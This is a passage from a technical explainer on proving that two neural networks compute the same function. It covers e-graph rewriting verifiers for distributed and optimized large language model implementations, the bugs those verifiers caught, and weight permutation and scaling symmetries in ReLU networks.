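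The case against verifying equivalence is convincing for arbitrary pairs of large models and all prompts, but weaker for a small transformer and its eight-bit copy, compared on short prompts that differ in a few words. Bounds on products, softmax and weight differences already exist separately, and a tool that combines them could plausibly produce strict proofs for such a pair. Scaling that tool to Mistral Large 4 would still mean handling thousands of times more parameters, along with longer prompts and more layers, each of which loosens the bounds further.

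## Proving equivalence by rewriting one network into the other

Size is a much smaller obstacle when both networks use the same weights. Companies split large language models across many processors, and engineers rewrite them to run faster. Neither change is meant to alter the function the model computes. Verifiers can prove such changes correct for models with more than 400 billion parameters, about 100,000 times as many as the digit network that QEBVerif compared with its eight-bit copy. The verifiers treat the weights as unknowns and analyze only the operations, so a proof of implementation equivalence holds for all values of the weights.

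### One matrix product on two devices

Suppose a layer multiplies a row x of four numbers by a weight matrix W with four rows:

x = (1, 2, 3, 4), rows of W: (1, 0), (2, 1), (0, 3), (1, 1)

The product xW is (9, 15). Device 1 multiplies the first two entries of x by the first two rows of W and gets (5, 2). Device 2 multiplies the remaining entries by the remaining rows and gets (4, 13). Adding the two partial results gives (9, 15).

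These numbers test only one case, but the reason it works is general. Each entry of xW is a sum of four products, and the split merely groups them into two pairs. If x₁ and x₂ are the halves of x, and W₁ and W₂ the top and bottom halves of W, then

xW = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂

for all matrices of matching sizes.

The devices have to communicate to do the addition, and programmers can get this step wrong. If they leave it out, device 1 continues with (5, 2), which has the right shape, so the program doesn't crash. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces 19 bugs from real systems. In four of them the program left out this addition, and in another four it performed an unnecessary one.

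*It Takes Two to Entangle* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar bug at ByteDance. A program split the input X into X₁ and X₂ and the weights A into A₁ and A₂, when every device should have had a full copy of A. The devices computed X₁A₁ and X₂A₂, but not X₁A₂ or X₂A₁. All intermediate results had the expected size, so checking sizes would not have caught the error.

### Storing every equal form in an e-graph

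To compare two programs, a verifier first turns each into a computation graph. The graph's nodes are operations such as "multiply" or "add", and its edges carry arrays of numbers. The verifier then applies rewrite rules, such as the equation for xW above. Each rule replaces one pattern of operations with another that always gives the same result.

An e-graph keeps every form of a program that rewriting produces. A tool that replaced the old form each time could easily choose a rewrite that doesn't lead to the other program, since the one that does may look useless at first. The e-graph groups expressions known to be equal into classes, and a rewrite only adds to a class or merges two of them. If ten operations in a row each have two equal forms, they make up 1,024 different programs, but the e-graph needs only twenty entries, because each operation refers to a class of inputs instead of one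 particular expression.

Suppose the layer also subtracts a row e, so that it computes y = xW − e. In the distributed version, the devices add their partial results, each keeps one half of the sum, and each subtracts its own half of e. The proof, which follows an example from Wang and colleagues, goes like this:

1. The user states how the inputs correspond: joining x₁ and x₂ gives x, and similarly for W and e.
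2. The splitting rule puts x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ into the same class as xW.
3. The distributed program computes exactly these two products, so the sum of its partial results belongs to that class too.
4. Device 1 keeps the first half of the sum, d₁, and device 2 the second half, d₂. Joining d₁ and d₂ restores the sum, so the joined row enters the class as well.
5. A second rule states that subtracting two joined rows gives the same result as subtracting the halves and joining afterwards. This puts y into the same class as d₁ − e₁ joined to d₂ − e₂, which is what the devices output.

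With e = (2, 5), the devices output 7 and 10, and the single-device program outputs (7, 10). If the programmer had forgotten the addition, step 3 would still derive the sum of the partial results, but no later operation in the distributed program would use it, so the two outputs would stay in different classes.

Once two expressions are in the same class, applying the same operation to both gives equal results, so the e-graph automatically merges those results too. Long identical stretches of the programs therefore need no rules. Some rules can be applied forever, such as the rule that any array equals itself reshaped and then reshaped back. Wang and colleagues apply such a rule only if the expression it would create, or part of it, already occurs in one of the programs.

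### Four verifiers for large models

Three of the four main systems use e-graphs. The fourth, *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025), is built around the SMT solver Z3 instead.

| System | Programs it compares | Largest models | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | a training step on one device and on many | DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | up to half a day |
| Scalify | a model's forward pass on one device and on 32 cores | Llama-3.1 (405 billion) | 2 min 37 s |
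| Entangle | a model on one device and on many | GPT, Qwen2 and Llama-3 | 10 to 245 s |
| Emerge | the same model in two software libraries | Mistral (12 billion) | 11 to 350 s |

TrainVerify covers the most computation, because a training step also includes computing the gradients and updating the weights. The full-size formulas are too large for Z3, so Lu and colleagues shrink them. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different numbers, and they prove that equivalence on suitably small matrices implies equivalence on large ones. The small version must keep at least one addition in every product. If a product is split over two devices, each half needs two rows of weights, so the four rows in the example above are enough to represent thousands. TrainVerify also cuts the model into stages and proves each one separately, which requires a record of how every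 array in one program corresponds to arrays in the other.

Zulkifli and colleagues object that many production systems do not keep this record. They also write that TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, while Lu and colleagues report at most half a day for their largest models. Scalify, the tool by Zulkifli and colleagues, took far less than half a day on a six-core processor with 16 GB of memory, but its test covered only the forward pass, so the times are not directly comparable.

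Scalify is fast because it handles a whole array as one object, so its running time doesn't depend on the array's size. It records facts such as "these 32 pieces, joined, give the original" or "these pieces must still be added", and derives new facts at each operation. It took 48 seconds for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. A Llama model with 50 times as many parameters and 126 layers took about three times as long. When a layer has the same structure as an earlier one, Scalify reuses the earlier result.

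Some of the hardest bugs to see put the numbers in an array in the wrong order. Take two rows, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Swapping rows and columns gives (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6). Regrouping the numbers in pairs, in their original order, gives (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6). Both results have three rows of two, so a later operation can run on either. One such bug in Amazon's software mixed up two dimensions after the attention step. Scalify uses symbols for the dimensions to describe each sequence of such operations, then checks whether the two sequences put every dimension in the same place.

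Entangle, the tool by Wang and colleagues, works through the single-device program one operation at a time and looks for a way to rebuild each result from the distributed program's arrays. It may only rearrange, join or add them, because needing any further computation would mean the distributed program had left some work undone. When the search fails, Entangle reports the operation where it stopped, so the programmer knows where to look.

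### Finding the rewrite rules automatically

The first three systems compare versions of one program. Emerge, the tool from *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compares programs written by different people. It checks the reference versions in Hugging Face's Transformers library against the faster ones in vLLM, a system for serving language models. The two versions may use different operations for the same step, so nobody could write all the necessary rewrite rules in advance.

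Emerge therefore runs both programs and looks for places where they produce the same numbers. In GPT-2, for example, one library stores a weight matrix with rows and columns swapped and calls a different multiplication routine. Emerge detects the matching results, replaces the specific arrays with variables, and proposes a general rule. Some rules hold only under certain conditions. For instance, cutting an array into pieces 512 wide is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces only if the array is 1,536 wide.

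Emerge checks each proposed rule before using it, because the rule could be a coincidence. On the five models in its main test, it used 86 rules, counting repeats. Z3 proved 64 of them, and the other 22 only passed random tests. Many of those 22 concern attention, which vLLM computes in a single routine that Emerge cannot inspect. If a model's equivalence depends on a rule that was only tested, Emerge has not proved that equivalence in the sense used for the other verifiers.

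Random testing is better evidence here than for two trained ReLU networks. Additions, multiplications and exponentials produce smooth functions, and two different functions of this kind can agree on only a negligible share of inputs, so in exact arithmetic one random input would almost certainly reveal a difference. But real routines round their results, so the test has to tolerate small discrepancies. The routines may also use different code for long inputs that the test doesn't cover.

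### Bugs found and missed

Zulkifli and colleagues reproduced 19 bugs, and Scalify detected 17 of them, each in under a minute. It missed the other two, which arose outside the stage that produces the computation graph. Scalify also found five new bugs in Amazon's software. In one of these, the two versions used different number formats to calculate token positions.

Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs, compared with seven for TTrace, a tool that compares intermediate values numerically. Of the three it missed, two were in program branches that its inputs did not trigger, and one was in the weight-loading code. Emerge also found eight new problems, all of which developers confirmed. For example, some attention routines for GPT-2 silently ignored a setting that scales the attention scores. In another case, vLLM left out a scaling step for Qwen1, an older language model, but only on inputs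 longer than the model's base context window, so comparing the two libraries on short prompts would not have revealed the problem.

Entangle may also raise a false alarm on a correct program if the two versions apply their operations in different orders or with different optimisations. Wang and colleagues assume that the order and optimisations match, and they report no false alarms so far. TrainVerify has a different limitation when a training system deliberately computes an approximation, such as sending each token to experts on only a few machines. A user can tell TrainVerify to replace this step with the exact version, but the proof then does not cover the program that actually runs.

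### Why this does not contradict the hardness theorems

Deciding whether two ReLU networks are equivalent is coNP-complete, yet Scalify takes less than three minutes on a model with 405 billion parameters. Both can be true because rewriting tools work on an easier problem and may fail to solve it.

The network built from an unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula is equivalent to the zero network, but only because of the specific values of its weights. A tool that treats weights as unknowns cannot prove this, since the claim is false for other weights. Adding rewrite rules about specific numbers would settle some of these cases. But a list of rewrites is a checkable proof, and probably not every equivalent pair has a short proof.

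The pairs that engineers care about are much easier to verify. Somebody derived one program from the other in a series of standard steps, usually layer by layer, so a short derivation exists and the verifier can search for it in roughly the right place. The tools are still incomplete on such pairs. For example, Scalify can't verify a correct program if it lacks a rule that the proof needs.

None of these systems compares two different sets of weights. After fine-tuning, the proof would correctly fail at the first changed matrix, because the two networks no longer compute the same function. Emerge, however, matches weights by value, with a default tolerance of 0.01. Many weights in language models are not much larger than that, so Emerge might match a lightly fine-tuned matrix to the original. It is therefore safer to check separately that both programs load the same weights.

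All four systems also reason about real numbers, so their proofs don't bound the rounding differences caused by splitting a sum. Lu and colleagues consider ignoring rounding an advantage because it lets them tell bugs from numerical noise, which is difficult when only comparing outputs. Their argument is fair when the goal is to find bugs, but a guarantee about the deployed network's outputs still needs a rounding bound.

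### Changing the weights without changing the function

Some rewrites change the weights but preserve the function. One can reorder the neurons in a layer, as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, because their contributions are added together. Because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c.

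The maximum network has the neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), with output weights 1, 1 and −1. Swapping the first two and scaling all three, by 4, 0.5 and 10, gives

k₁ = ReLU(4x₂), k₂ = ReLU(0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂), k₃ = ReLU(−10x₂), output = 0.25k₁ + 2k₂ − 0.1k₃

At (4, −2), the original computes 6 + 0 − 2 = 4. The new version has k₁ = 0, k₂ = 3 and k₃ = 20, so it computes 0 + 6 − 2 = 4. The two networks also agree on every other input, although the neuron in each position has different weights than before. The factor c must be positive. If c = −1, for example, ReLU(−z) is 0 wherever ReLU(z) is positive.

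The neurons in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons can be ordered within their layers in about 10^316 ways, and each ordering allows infinitely many scalings. But a program can quickly test whether two networks differ only in these ways. It scales every neuron in the first hidden layer so that its largest incoming weight has absolute value 1, adjusts the outgoing weights to compensate, and sorts the neurons by their incoming weights. If two neurons now have the same incoming weights and bias, it merges them. It then repeats these steps for the next layer. If the two networks are identical at the end, they compute the same function, and no solver is needed. This procedure turns both versions in the example into the same network.

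### When the function determines the weights

For some networks, any other network with the same layout and the same function is a reordered and rescaled copy. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (2020), Phuong and Lampert construct such a network for every layout in which no layer is wider than the one before it.

Their argument uses the position of a neuron's crease to find its incoming weights up to scale, and the change in slope across the crease to find how strongly the neuron affects the output. In deeper layers, a neuron's crease bends where it crosses the creases of earlier layers, so these bends show which layer the neuron belongs to.

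Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved a similar result in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) for architectures in which no layer is narrower than the input. They call any further way to change the parameters without changing the function a hidden symmetry. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that networks without hidden symmetries become rarer as depth increases and more common as width and input dimension increase.

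Both theorems state that such networks exist, not that every network with these layouts is one of them. The maximum network satisfies the condition on width in the 2023 theorem, but it has a hidden symmetry. The larger of two numbers is also

ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

The original network has two neurons with a crease at x₂ = 0, and this one has two with a crease at x₁ = 0. In each network the two creases cancel, so the function has no crease there. No reordering or scaling of neurons turns one network into the other.

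Restricting the inputs allows more weight changes that leave the network's output the same. If both inputs run from 1 to 10, the neuron ReLU(−x₂) always outputs 0, so changing its output weight to 1,000 has no effect. When several neurons are always active, one can often be replaced by adjusting the weights of the others.

### What a comparison of weights can prove

If the weights of two networks match after sorting and scaling, the networks are equivalent on every input. Networks whose weights do not match may still be equivalent, as the two maximum networks show. A mismatch proves a difference only if the function of one of the networks is already known to determine its weights. Establishing this for a trained network can be as hard as deciding equivalence. It requires showing, for instance, that every neuron becomes active on some input, and for the last neuron of the 3-SAT network that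 means deciding whether the formula is satisfiable.

The test also has no useful approximate version. If a neuron has an output weight of 0.0001, its incoming weights can change a great deal while the network's output barely changes, so two networks may be epsilon-equivalent for a tiny ε and still have very different weights. Pruned, quantized and fine-tuned copies will normally fail the test.

Comparing weights is most useful for recognising a disguised copy or for preparing the networks for another proof method. If someone has shuffled the neurons, sorting and scaling them in both networks can restore the neuron pairs that a differential verifier needs. If the copy has also been pruned or fine-tuned, an exact sort may put neurons in the wrong place, and a program would have to match each neuron with the most similar one instead. This matching does not have to be proven correct, because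 a bad match cannot make the final proof wrong as long as every change preserves the network's function.
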